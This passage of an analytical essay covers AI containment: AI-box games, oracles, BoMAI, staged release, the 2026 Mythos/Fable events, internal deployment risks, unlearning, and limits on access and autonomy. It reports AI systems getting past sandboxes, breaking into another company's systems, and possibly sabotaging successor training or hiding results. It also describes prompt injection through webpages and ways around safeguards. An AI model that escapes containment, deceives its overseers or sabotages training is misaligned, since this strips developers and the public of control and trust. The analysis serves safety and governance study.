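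Yudkowsky played the AI in five games and won three. He won the first two, in March and July 2002, after promising to pay the gatekeeper $10 in the first and $20 in the second if he failed. His later essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* describes three more games against people who had offered thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He won the first of these and lost the next two, then stopped because he disliked what losing did to him. The stakes are slightly uncertain, because a footnote in the book's supplement describes a bet in which the gatekeeper risked $20 and Yudkowsky risked nothing, the reverse of the 2002 arrangement.

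This is very weak evidence about how often persuasion works. Even if the five games were a random sample, three wins would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They were not a random sample, and Yudkowsky thought that the later gatekeepers were mostly curious, whereas the first two had said they could not imagine giving in. Another player, Tuxedage, reports one win in each role in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, and *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a gatekeeper's defeat. But players choose whether to write about their games, so we can't estimate a success rate from these reports either.

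Without transcripts, nobody outside the games can tell whether the winning arguments would work on a real gatekeeper. Yudkowsky's rules, which he wrote after the second game, forbid the gatekeeper to leave early or consult friends. They also let the AI player decide the result of any test, so if the gatekeeper asks for a cure for cancer, the AI player can provide one that counts as genuine. On the other hand, a real superintelligence might be far more persuasive than Yudkowsky and have much longer than two hours. He calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which seems right.

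Some gatekeepers in the games had said that nothing could persuade them to release the AI, and if the reports are honest, they were wrong. A developer shouldn't rely on an employee's resolve to contain an AI. But the game does not test Alice's situation. If the gatekeeper accepts a blueprint for a tiny factory that the AI could obviously use to escape, the AI has not won under the rules, because nobody has voluntarily released it.

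### Oracles and the size of an answer

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines a compromise called an Oracle AI, which acts on the world only by answering questions. People can use the system's knowledge but take any actions themselves. Armstrong and his co-authors found that even this restricted design presents considerable challenges. The design also covers a wide range of systems, since an answer could be one word or the plans for a power station.

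One way to compare oracles is by how much information their answers can carry. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so twenty such answers can distinguish 2^20 messages, or about a million. A written report can carry far more. If the oracle chooses each token (a word or piece of a word) from a vocabulary of 100,000, each token can carry log₂(100,000), or about 16.6 bits, and a report of 10,000 tokens can carry up to about 166,000 bits. Most possible reports are gibberish that no reader would accept, so a sensible report carries much less, but it still gives the oracle far more choice than twenty yes-or-no answers do.

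The number of possible answers matters because it affects who writes the plan. If a hospital asks whether to buy scanner A or scanner B, the oracle can only choose between two purchases the hospital has already considered, so the worst outcome is the worse of the two. If the hospital asks for a 10,000-token strategy, the oracle may propose something nobody there has thought about, and its dangers may be hidden in the details.

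Still, bits are a poor measure of danger. An officer who asks whether a radar signal is a real missile attack gets a one-bit answer, and a wrong answer could start a war. Twenty yes-or-no answers could guide a chemist to the most poisonous compound in a library of a million. The harm depends on what people have arranged to do with each answer, which the number of bits doesn't measure.

Long outputs can also be fairly safe. Suppose the oracle writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, and a small, well-tested program checks every step. If the program then deletes the proof and reports only "valid" or "invalid", people receive one bit instead of 166,000, and they can rely on it without trusting the oracle. They need to state the theorem themselves, since a valid proof of the wrong statement could mislead them, and the checker must not have a bug that the proof could exploit. Keeping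 the proof and reading it brings back some of the risk, because the text might persuade them of something or hide a message.

| Output | Most that reaches people | What limits the harm |
|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no answer | 1 bit | The worse of two plans that people have prepared |
| Twenty yes-or-no answers | 20 bits | The worst item on a list of about a million |
| A 10,000-token report | About 166,000 bits | What readers will do on its advice |
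| A 10,000-token proof that only a checker sees | 1 bit | The accuracy of the checker and of the stated theorem |

### An agent with nothing to gain outside

Narrow outputs limit what a system can do if it tries to influence the world. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, try instead to remove its reason for trying. They describe an agent called BoMAI, short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, which learns by reinforcement. It takes actions, receives rewards between 0 and 1, and chooses the actions that it predicts will bring the most reward. Such an agent would normally have a reason to seize power, because it could then give itself the maximum reward and stop anyone from interfering. The box is meant to remove this reason:

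1. The computer is in a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types back text and rewards. No information can leave while the door is shut.
2. BoMAI works in episodes of *m* steps. In each episode, it maximises the expected value of r₁ + r₂ + … + r_m, the rewards from that episode alone, and ignores all later ones.
3. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens. Any remaining steps earn a reward of zero.
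4. BoMAI can therefore affect the outside world only after the operator leaves, when all the rewards it cares about are fixed. Power over the outside world cannot increase them.

An ordinary box has to hold a system that may be trying to escape. BoMAI's box still has to be opaque, but it also leaves the agent with nothing to gain by escaping.

However, BoMAI has to learn how the world works, and it could learn the wrong model. In one possible model, its reward is the number that the operator types. In another, its reward is the number stored in a particular part of the computer's memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models fit all the evidence. But an agent that used the second model would have a reason to influence the outside world, by persuading the operator to start something there that later changes the stored number.

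Cohen and colleagues deal with this by penalising models that need a lot of memory. BoMAI initially gives each model a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1 and ℓ is the number of memory cells the model needs for its calculations during an episode. If β is 1/2, ten extra cells make a model 1,024 times less likely at the start. A model that tracks outside events during the episode should need more cells than one that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens. Cohen and colleagues prove that as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually settles permanently on harmless models approaches 1.

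The proof assumes that the dangerous models need more memory than a perfectly accurate one. The evidence for this is only suggestive. Among the better programs on a public leaderboard for reinforcement learning, those that dealt with larger environments used more memory. The proof also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer, and that the models BoMAI considers include a true model of the world. To meet that last condition, BoMAI would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives, which no real computer could do. The guarantee also applies only in the long run. For the early period, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI would learn that opening the door ends its rewards well before it learned enough about the outside to make elaborate plans.

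Even if all this worked, BoMAI's answers could be wrong. The operator decides the reward, so the agent has an incentive to be convincing, and correct answers earn more only if the operator can recognise them. Cohen and colleagues suggest using the next episode to ask for the best argument against the previous answer. They don't consider deception dangerous here, because an agent with no goals in the outside world leaves people free to adjust the system until it works. That is reasonable if the worry is an AI takeover, since the design removes a motive for large-scale harm. But a bad answer can still do harm. BoMAI could be rewarded for a convincing but faulty bridge design, whether or not the bridge would stand, and somebody might build it before anybody finds the fault.

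### Services and scientists

Drexler returned to the subject in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which argues that people could get the benefits of superintelligence from a large collection of AI services, without building one general agent. Each service performs a task, such as translation, engineering design or the development of new services. A translation system may need broad knowledge of the world, but that doesn't mean it has goals for the world. Developers can also limit a service by restricting the information and resources it receives.

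He applies the same thinking to advice. Suppose a city council asks an AI how to prevent floods. If developers optimise the system to reduce flooding, it may do better by frightening the council into choosing a particular wall. If they optimise it to predict what would happen if the council chose each option, it need not gain anything by influencing the choice. This answers part of the objection about Alice, since advice can be good without being designed to make her obey. But if developers can score only the prediction for the option the council actually chooses, the system may still do better by steering the council towards whichever option is easiest to predict.

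Drexler accepts that his model brings many risks. Competition may favour systems whose messages are appealing in harmful ways, and someone could use the services to build a dangerous general agent. He says the model mitigates the problem of controlling such agents but doesn't solve it. Services can also do a great deal when people connect them, so limiting each one doesn't necessarily limit the whole.

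In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would express uncertainty as probabilities. The system could help researchers, or act as a guardrail by estimating how likely another AI's proposed action is to cause harm. As a guardrail, it needs to output only a number for each action. But people could also ask it which action would most likely achieve a goal, and then take that action. The system would still have no goals, but the person using it would be in much the same position as Alice.

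### What containment costs

Babcock and colleagues rate containment mechanisms by the burden they impose. A mechanism is light if it takes developers about as much effort as creating and using a software library. It is medium if it noticeably worsens the AI's performance or makes it harder to develop, and heavy if it severely reduces performance, ease of development or usefulness. An accessible off switch imposes almost no burden. Restricting a system to a few multiple-choice answers is heavy, although Babcock and colleagues consider it an effective way to stop the AI from persuading people to release it. BoMAI would surely be heavy too, because it requires shutting one operator in a room for each episode.

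The scale measures a mechanism's cost, which doesn't necessarily reflect its strength. In 2016, Babcock and colleagues thought that the research of the time needed only light containment and that developers wouldn't adopt anything heavier. But they thought light containment would probably be too weak for systems that had shown they could improve themselves. They also knew of no work on which mechanisms were best for projects that couldn't afford heavy containment.

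The dilemma rules out one kind of containment, because a system that has no effects at all can't be useful. Most proposals allow some effects, and how much usefulness they sacrifice depends largely on whether people can check the output without trusting the system. If an AI finds the factors of a huge number, anyone can check them by multiplying, so strict containment sacrifices very little. A proposed drug is harder to check, but regulators already require trials of drugs that people invent. If the output is a machine that no engineer understands, containment may sacrifice nearly all of the machine's usefulness, and Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement is persuasive about such cases.

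Containment can remove most of a system's usefulness and still be the better choice. As an invented example, suppose an unrestricted system would produce benefits worth 100, with a 5% chance of a disaster that does 10,000 worth of harm. Its expected value is 100 − 500, or −400. If heavy containment reduces the benefits to 30 and the chance of disaster to 0.1%, the expected value is 30 − 10, or 20.

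The developer may not see it that way. If it receives all the benefits but would bear only 1% of the harm from a disaster, the unrestricted system is worth 95 to it and the contained one about 30. Vinge's point about competition is strongest here. The book's supplement similarly argues that companies connect their models to the internet, email and other tools because access makes money. A company might therefore refuse to use a container even if it were safe, useful and a net benefit to everyone together.

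## Does the choice between releasing a model and locking it up cover the options?

People often argue as if a company that has built a powerful model could only release it or lock it up. In *Locked Down*, the policy writer Anton Leicht imagines an essay for each side. A libertarian would demand abundant intelligence for everybody and call state control of a new technology illiberal and dangerous. A security hawk would answer that states have always taken charge of technologies that could threaten them, from tanks to supercomputers, and that AI capable of attacking critical infrastructure is no exception. Leicht says he can't quite bring himself to write either essay.

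By November 2026, some people who build the models had moved towards locking them up. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources to describe a debate about whether the two companies should stop releasing their most advanced models and use them only internally. Some insiders would rather the companies stopped training new models entirely, which is a third option.

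Release also comes in degrees. A developer can let different people use a model on different terms.

### The steps between open and closed

OpenAI tried a middle course as early as 2019 with GPT-2, a language model it released in stages. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the gaps between stages gave the company time to study risks and benefits as the models grew larger. In 2022 the researcher Toby Shevlane proposed "structured access", in which people use a model through an interface the developer controls, without receiving a copy.

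Two lists of the possible steps followed in 2023. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, gives six levels. Brammer (2023), in *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, a report for a think tank called the Institute for Security and Technology, gives seven, numbered from 0. They line up roughly as follows. (An API is a connection through which other programs send requests to the model.)

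| What outsiders get | Solaiman's level | Brammer's level |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Fully closed | 0: Fully closed |
| A description of the model | – | 1: Paper publication |
| The model, a step at a time | Gradual or staged access | – |
| Use of the model on somebody else's computers | Hosted access; cloud-based or API access | 2: Query API access; 3: Modular API access |
| A copy of the weights | Downloadable access | 4: Gated downloadable access; 5: Non-gated downloadable access |
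| The weights and the other components | Fully open | 6: Fully open access |

Both authors use "access" to mean people's access to the model, so their lists grade release and not what the running model can reach.

Solaiman sees a tension between concentrating power and mitigating risk along the whole gradient, since a closed model is harder to misuse but leaves its benefits and influence with one company. Brammer tries to identify which risks grow with each step. Malicious use, failures to comply with rules, the removal of humans from decisions, and abilities that the developers didn't foresee all become more likely as access widens. The risk of a careless race between developers increases only at the highest levels of access, and only if the winner takes all. The risk of reinforcing social bias rises and falls along the gradient. Because there was little data, some of these findings are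 the informed judgement of an expert working group rather than measurements.

More recent proposals make the steps conditional. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue in *Beyond the Binary* that developers should open a model only when credible evidence shows they can manage its risks. Solaiman (2025), in *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, points out that an available model may still be hard to use. People without the right hardware can do little with a large model's weights, while a closed model with a simple chat window can reach millions of people, including bad actors. The level of release is therefore a poor guide to how many people use a model.

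### Mythos, Fable and Astra

Anthropic moved one family of models through several of these levels in 2026. According to AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*, the company began using the first version of Claude Mythos internally on 24 February. In April it announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to members of a programme for securing important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 further organisations. The model had already found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about. Anthropic wanted defenders to fix such flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

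The programme later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* says that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimates that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that the company would not release the model widely until it had "highly robust safeguards" against misuse for hacking.

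On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners. *Behold Mythos!* describes the two as identical apart from their safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable's safeguards stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology.

Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for foreign nationals. The order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, according to Fortune (2026), so a block by country would not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that the company disabled both models for all customers, and The Economist, in a leader that Mint reprinted, writes that Anthropic saw this as the only way to comply. On 26 June the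 government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, after Anthropic had changed its safety protections.

The same arrangement continued through the autumn. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that in September Fable 5.1 became generally available while Mythos 5.1 stayed with vetted partners. That month, OpenAI similarly limited the full cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra to a small group. By late November, Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.2 to approved security teams and life scientists (*Claude Mythos 5.2*), and the public version, Fable 5.2, had the same underlying model. Approved security teams could also apply for advanced cyber functions on models that anybody can use, such as Claude Opus 5.5.

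Anthropic released Mythos with safeguards but withheld the version without them. Axios describes the first, a public version that arrived less than three months after Anthropic had judged the model too disruptive for general use. AI Futures Notes means the second when it says, about four months after internal use began, that Anthropic was still withholding Mythos. Describing the model only as released or withheld would leave out the safeguards, which Anthropic and the government spent June negotiating over.

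The safeguards don't necessarily make the public version much less useful. On one test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic reports scores of 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, and attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened. Security researchers may lose far more, but Anthropic reports only the Mythos score for its cybersecurity tests, so the two versions can't be compared there.

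### Released or withheld, tight or loose

A model's release status also leaves open how tightly anybody has bounded it. All four combinations occurred in 2026.

| | Tightly bounded | Loosely bounded |
|---|---|---|
| **Released** | Fable 5, for hacking and sensitive biology: the public can use it, but safeguards block risky requests | GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai: anyone can alter it and connect it to any tools |
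| **Withheld** | OpenAI's unreleased model, after the company pulled it back over safety concerns | The same model earlier, when it got past its sandbox and posted benchmark results online |

The bottom row follows a single model. OpenAI pulled it back after this and other incidents, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*. That changed how the company could use the model, but not its release status. The model's earlier use belongs in the right-hand column because the boundary did not hold, though a table based on the company's plans would have put it on the left.

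The top row also needs a qualification, because Fable's safeguards cover particular subjects, and a customer who connects it to a company's files may still give it wide permissions for ordinary work. The table therefore classifies uses of a model more accurately than models themselves. There is also little public information for the bottom row, since outsiders can try a released model but have to rely on its developer to learn what an internal one may do.

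### Behind closed doors

The strongest models belong in that bottom row for part of the time they are in use. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. It expects future systems to stay in internal use for long periods, and perhaps permanently.

Ordinary products rarely hurt outsiders before they go on sale. Transformer gives the hypothetical example of General Motors letting its staff race souped-up trucks in a sealed arena, where only the staff could get hurt. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks unreleased AI is more like a new aeroplane that falls on people during a test flight. In July 2026, for instance, OpenAI models that the public could not use broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

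Transformer also describes dangers that don't require a model to escape. Researchers often test versions of a model without its usual guardrails, and a dishonest employee could use one for a cyberattack or give its weights to a foreign government. Models also write much of the code that produces their successors. A model could deliberately interfere with that work by changing some numbers or hiding an inconvenient result, and nobody might notice. *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* raises the concern, based on a review of public materials, that companies leave most of this internal work unmonitored. The review could have missed monitoring that companies keep private, but outsiders can't check private monitoring.

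METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that even storing a powerful model's weights could be an unacceptable risk, because somebody might steal them. METR, which tests AI models, wants developers to forecast a model's capabilities before training, test for dangerous ones earlier, and protect whistleblowers better.

Rules have mostly been written around release, and researchers have complained about this for some time. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, concluded that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, examined American and European rules as of 2025 and identified three gaps that could let internal systems escape oversight, including ambiguity about whether the rules cover such systems at all. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need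 to Have About Regulating AI*, published by the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, calls for safeguards on risky uses behind closed doors as well as on public releases.

A newer American arrangement is also timed around release. According to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, the government asks leading developers to submit their most powerful models for assessment 30 days before release. Mythos had been in internal use for 105 days when Fable 5 came out, so a test on that timetable would have begun on about day 75 of internal use. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that the government has not published the framework, so it is unclear even which models it covers.

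AI Futures Notes makes the most radical argument about this, that delaying public release can make things worse. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. A company uses its newest model internally to help develop a more capable one.
2. If the first model has bad goals, or serves only a few people, it can pass those goals on to its successor.
3. A catastrophe might happen only after the successor's release, but by then it is probably too late to intervene. The successor may be able to appear safe, outmanoeuvre its opponents or escape, and competition will push the company to release it.
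4. Delaying release therefore misses the dangerous step. It also widens the gap between what the company has and what everybody else has seen, so the public and governments have less time to react.

The post concludes that developers shouldn't delay release unless they also slow down development and internal use. For models close to automating AI research, it favors companies releasing each model publicly before using it for that research, the reverse of normal practice. It argues that a limited release to partners, such as Glasswing's, would miss most of the benefits.

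The post gives weight to several objections. Delaying release probably reduces misuse in the short term, especially in biology, where defence is harder than in computer security. Public release lets competitors use a model to speed up their own AI research, which the post calls plausibly the biggest drawback. Delaying release may also be a political step towards delaying the rest.

The argument convincingly identifies cases where withholding a model protects no one. The incidents of July 2026 involved unreleased models, so delaying release would not have prevented them. The argument is less convincing on whether earlier release would help. The benefit depends on outsiders noticing a danger and acting on it in time, whereas a criminal can start using a new hacking tool the day it is released. A company could also narrow the gap by showing outsiders its internal models without letting the public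 use them.

OpenAI has begun to try this. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi reports that on 16 November the company signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose first task is to examine models during training and internal use. Apollo Research is sending a team of six for four months, partly to check the claim that models have not tried to subvert their developers during internal use. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Zvi welcomes the scheme but objects that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

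Anthropic, for its part, told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

### Weights that nobody can recall

Releasing a model and locking it up are nearly the only options for one decision, whether to publish its weights. A developer either has published them or has not, and publication is permanent. Özcan and colleagues point out that users can cheaply retrain a published model to remove its safeguards, and that well-meaning users sometimes weaken them by accident. A licence can forbid misuse, but the developer often can't enforce it.

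Anthropic was able to disable Fable 5 for everyone on the day the June order arrived because it controlled the model customers were using. If the weights had been open and customers had downloaded them, the company could only have asked them to stop using the model.

A gated download can turn into a public one. Brammer describes how Meta released its LLaMA model in February 2023 to researchers it approved case by case. A week after Meta began taking requests, the weights had leaked online. The leak in effect moved LLaMA from level 4 to level 5, and Meta could not undo the change.

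Published models still differ in how easily people can run or reproduce them. A small model runs on a laptop, while a very large one may need hardware that few people own. The developer can also leave out the training data, which makes the model harder to reproduce. None of this restores the developer's control. A company can publish its weights later but can't undo publication, so it has a reason to wait whenever the risks are uncertain and little is lost by waiting.

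### How long does withholding last?

A developer can withhold only its own model. If somebody else soon publishes the weights of an equally capable model, restricting the original achieves little. In 2024, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months depending on the task, a figure Özcan and colleagues quote. By May 2026, its estimate was about four months.

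Taken literally, that would make Anthropic's delay almost as long as the lag. Four months from 24 February is 24 June, about two weeks after Fable 5 came out. But an average lag may be a poor guide to how long an unusually large advance takes to match. The Economist, writing after 30 June, judged that GLM 5.2 matched the best of the previous generation of American models, and expected Chinese developers to take longer to reach Mythos. They have fewer chips, and American companies are cracking down on distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on the outputs of a better one. The Economist still thought this would delay them by only months, or a year at most.

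Withholding a model can also lengthen the lag, since competitors need to query a model to distil it. Offering the model through an API weakens that protection even if the weights stay secret.

A few months may be valuable, depending on what people do with them. Suppose attackers will have an equally good model in 120 days. A bank that repairs a flaw within 90 days of learning about it is safe from that flaw, but a water company that updates its control systems once a year probably is not. On this reasoning, Project Glasswing makes sense as a head start for organisations that can use one, but less sense as a reason to keep the model from the public permanently.

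### Should governments restrict release?

The Economist opposes a permanent block partly because it thinks Chinese open-weight models would make one unworkable. America could ban those models at home and punish foreigners who used them, but China's own market would keep their makers in business. It also thinks a block would be undesirable even if it worked, because the few people with access would gain great power and because societies adapt better to gradual improvements than to several generations of progress at once. The Economist favors an evaluation period followed by a staggered release to trusted institutions. Politicians would decide how much risk to accept and leave the testing to industry bodies under government oversight, as in finance and electric power.

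The policy analyst Dean Ball, in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, argues that models like Mythos are both weapons and the next big thing in software. He therefore rejects nationalisation, which would keep useful models from the firms that need them. A government project might also struggle to employ the foreign researchers who make up as much as half of the research staff at leading companies. Ball also dislikes licensing, because he doubts that one agency could understand every risk of a general-purpose technology or resist political pressure. But he thinks Mythos shows that leaving the industry alone is unlikely to work either, and he wants private organisations to do much of the verifying of safety claims.

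Leicht expects governments to impose restrictions whatever commentators prefer. Officials will ask whether users can get round a model's safeguards or steal its weights, and companies can honestly answer only that this is unlikely or would take time. Leicht doubts that this will satisfy an intelligence agency. He also thinks a lockdown could last, because advanced AI depends on chips and data centres that a government can control, and a state with the best models could use them to watch anyone trying to catch up. He worries that a lockdown would concentrate power among intelligence officials or political appointees. He wants security measures that divide power between civilian and intelligence agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between government and third parties.

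Leicht and The Economist disagree most directly about whether a lockdown can last, which seems to depend on whose models a government is trying to control. The American government showed in June that it could cut off worldwide access to an American company's model within a day. It has no similar power over a laboratory in China, except perhaps through control of chips, and so far the chip shortage has slowed Chinese developers without stopping them. A lockdown might therefore last in America while similar models spread abroad. Americans would then have the concentration of power that worries Leicht, but only part of the security meant to justify it.

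## How can capability, access and autonomy be limited by degrees?

A company that wants a safer programming assistant can weaken the model, block it from more of the customer's files, or require it to get permission more often. These are limits on capability (what a system is able to do when it tries), access (what it can reach) and autonomy (how much it decides and does without human approval). Developers can tighten each limit gradually, but they measure the three quite differently.

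### Removing an ability or suppressing it

A developer who doesn't want a model to help with biological weapons can either remove the relevant knowledge from its weights or suppress it, which means leaving the knowledge there and trying to stop it from reaching the user.

Refusal training suppresses an ability by teaching the model to decline certain requests. Developers can also add a classifier, a separate program that checks the conversation and blocks dangerous parts. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a two-stage version for Anthropic's models. The first stage is a probe that uses little compute and monitors every exchange as the model writes, and the second is a stronger classifier. The system refused 0.05% of ordinary requests, and testers who attacked it found about one high-risk vulnerability for every 200,000 queries. However, *Shaping capabilities with token-level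 data filtering* (2026) describes classifiers as an extra option for developers who offer their models only through an API. Anybody who has the weights can run the model without the classifier.

Developers can try to limit what a model knows by filtering its training data, or by unlearning, which means training a finished model further to remove particular knowledge. But the knowledge often seems to survive unlearning. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* that existing methods mostly suppress hazardous knowledge, because the parameters that hold it also support ordinary abilities. Later training can then bring the knowledge back, even if the new data is unrelated.

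Their own method, REX, works on models built from "experts", which are sub-networks that a router switches on a few at a time. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Find the experts that hazardous text relies on more than general text does. If the router picks an expert for 30% of both kinds of text, for example, that expert is general-purpose. One that it picks for 12% of hazardous text and 2% of general text is a better candidate.
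2. Copy those experts, and weaken the originals.
3. Train the model on both kinds of text. Among the experts, hazardous text changes only the copies, and general text changes only the originals, which have to manage without the copies. The router learns to send hazardous text to the copies.
4. Cut the copies out, and use a little conventional unlearning to clean up what remains.

Jin and colleagues measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biological knowledge related to weapons. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. Qwen3.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, originally scored 83.2%. The best conventional unlearning method lowered this to 44.1%, but further training on 250 million tokens raised it back to 78.3%. With REX, the score rose only from 32.4% to 42.8%. The conventionally treated model ended with about 92% of the original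 model's advantage over guessing, and the REX model with about 31%.

The test is only a proxy, since answering exam questions is very different from making a weapon. The further training was ordinary fine-tuning, not a deliberate attempt to restore the knowledge. In the procedure Jin and colleagues describe, the developer puts the copied experts back for this training and removes them again before delivery. The result is therefore better evidence about a developer's own later training than about what a determined stranger could do with the published weights.

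*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) put filtering to a harder test. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing documents that a keyword list had linked to dangerous biology. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the main training documents. The researchers then tried to teach the models what they had missed. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on 300 million tokens of text. Their resistance was more than ten times better than that of safeguards added after training, and filtering did not seem to harm unrelated abilities. However, the models could still use dangerous knowledge supplied to them, for example through a search tool. None of the defences tested withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied documents.

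A low test score is therefore incomplete without a measure of how hard the ability is to restore. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) measures this as the computing needed to recover a lost ability through fine-tuning, and cites earlier work in which filtering took orders of magnitude more computing to undo. An ability that can be restored for $100 is in practice only suppressed, whatever the developer calls it. If restoring it costs as much as training a new model, it is about as absent as it can be.

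### Capability thresholds

Developers also set thresholds of dangerous capability at which they say they will tighten other limits. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, has two, called High and Critical. Roughly, a model reaches High if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical if it could create new ones. A High model needs strong safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and a Critical one needs them during development as well.

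Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background produce known kinds of weapons. CB-2 concerns significant help with novel weapons, which could do far more damage. The thresholds don't form a single scale of biological knowledge, because they differ in the kind of weapon and in who needs the help. For example, a model might teach beginners very well but be unable to help an expert.

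It is hard to tell when a model has crossed a threshold, because nobody can give it to would-be terrorists to test whether it helps them build biological or chemical weapons. O'Brien and colleagues quote two announcements from 2025 that show how companies deal with this. As a precaution, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as High in biology and chemistry. Anthropic activated stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" that the model could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy such weapons. A threshold therefore often marks the point at which a company can no longer show that a model is safe, which may come well before the model is dangerous.

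When a model crosses a capability threshold, a company can restrict access to the model or limit its autonomy without removing the capability.

### Files, networks, credentials and actions

Access limits apply to the connections between a system and its surroundings. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the research on attacks and defences by five boundaries between the agent and its user, its tools, the execution of its decisions, other agents, and the outside environment of webpages, emails and documents.

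Each boundary has a contract, which Jing and colleagues write as Γ = (T, A, C, S). It sets out how much trust, authority, capability and stored state may cross. A failure occurs only when something crosses with more than the contract allows. For example, an agent may read a webpage as information, but if it obeys an instruction hidden in the page, the page has gained an authority that nobody gave it. Such a contract is useful for defining a partial limit, because the boundary can be open for one purpose and closed for another.

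People who set up an agent usually work with concrete settings for files, network connections, credentials such as passwords and keys, and the kinds of action the agent may take. They can loosen or tighten each one.

| | Tight | Looser | Loosest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | A temporary workspace that disappears after the session | One folder, perhaps read-only or without permission to delete | The whole disk |
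| Networks | No connections | A list of approved addresses | Any address |
| Credentials | None inside the sandbox | A key for one session, which somebody can revoke separately | The user's own passwords and keys |
| Actions | Looking things up | Drafts and changes that somebody can undo | Sending, paying, publishing and deleting |

Several of these settings come from *How we contain Claude across products*, a May 2026 article by Anthropic's engineers. They don't match the five boundaries one for one. Code the agent runs may touch files, networks and credentials at once, and Jing and colleagues assign a failure to whichever boundary broke first. *Five Boundaries, Four Isolations*, a personal research note on wal.sh, points out that credentials have no boundary of their own in the scheme because they span two of them. The note suggests that this is why limits on credentials so often go unenforced.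 Its example is Microsoft Execution Containers, a tool for writing sandbox policies, which restricts files and, at least partly, networks but doesn't manage credentials.

Reversibility, the last row of the table, is easy to confuse with autonomy. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) separates them by treating reversibility as a property of the action, regardless of who authorises it. For example, if a manager approves a payment to a swindler, the approval doesn't make the money easier to recover.

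Access is better measured by its possible consequences than by the number of items a system can reach, since one bank password may matter more than 10,000 holiday photographs. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) proposes a measure of consequences called efficacy. Efficacy combines how much an agent can change its surroundings (minor, intermediate or comprehensive impact) with the kind of surroundings (simulated, mediated by people, or physical). An agent with minor impact in a simulation is at level 1, and each step up on either scale adds a level, up to 5. A system that can only observe is at level 0.

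By this measure, an agent with complete control of a simulation and a robot that can only nudge objects on a table are both at level 3. It is hard to see why these should count as equal, since nothing the agent does in a truly sealed simulation hurts anyone, while the robot might break something. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the levels only as a heuristic and say that the weightings may need adjusting. But anyone who defines such levels has to decide how much impact in one setting is worth a given impact in another, and there is no obvious way to do that.

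### Levels of autonomy

Engineers were grading automation long before there were language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the idea to a ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea equipment, and later to the levels that the car industry uses for automated driving. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the part the user plays. They illustrate them with a request for a report on the economic effects of generative AI:

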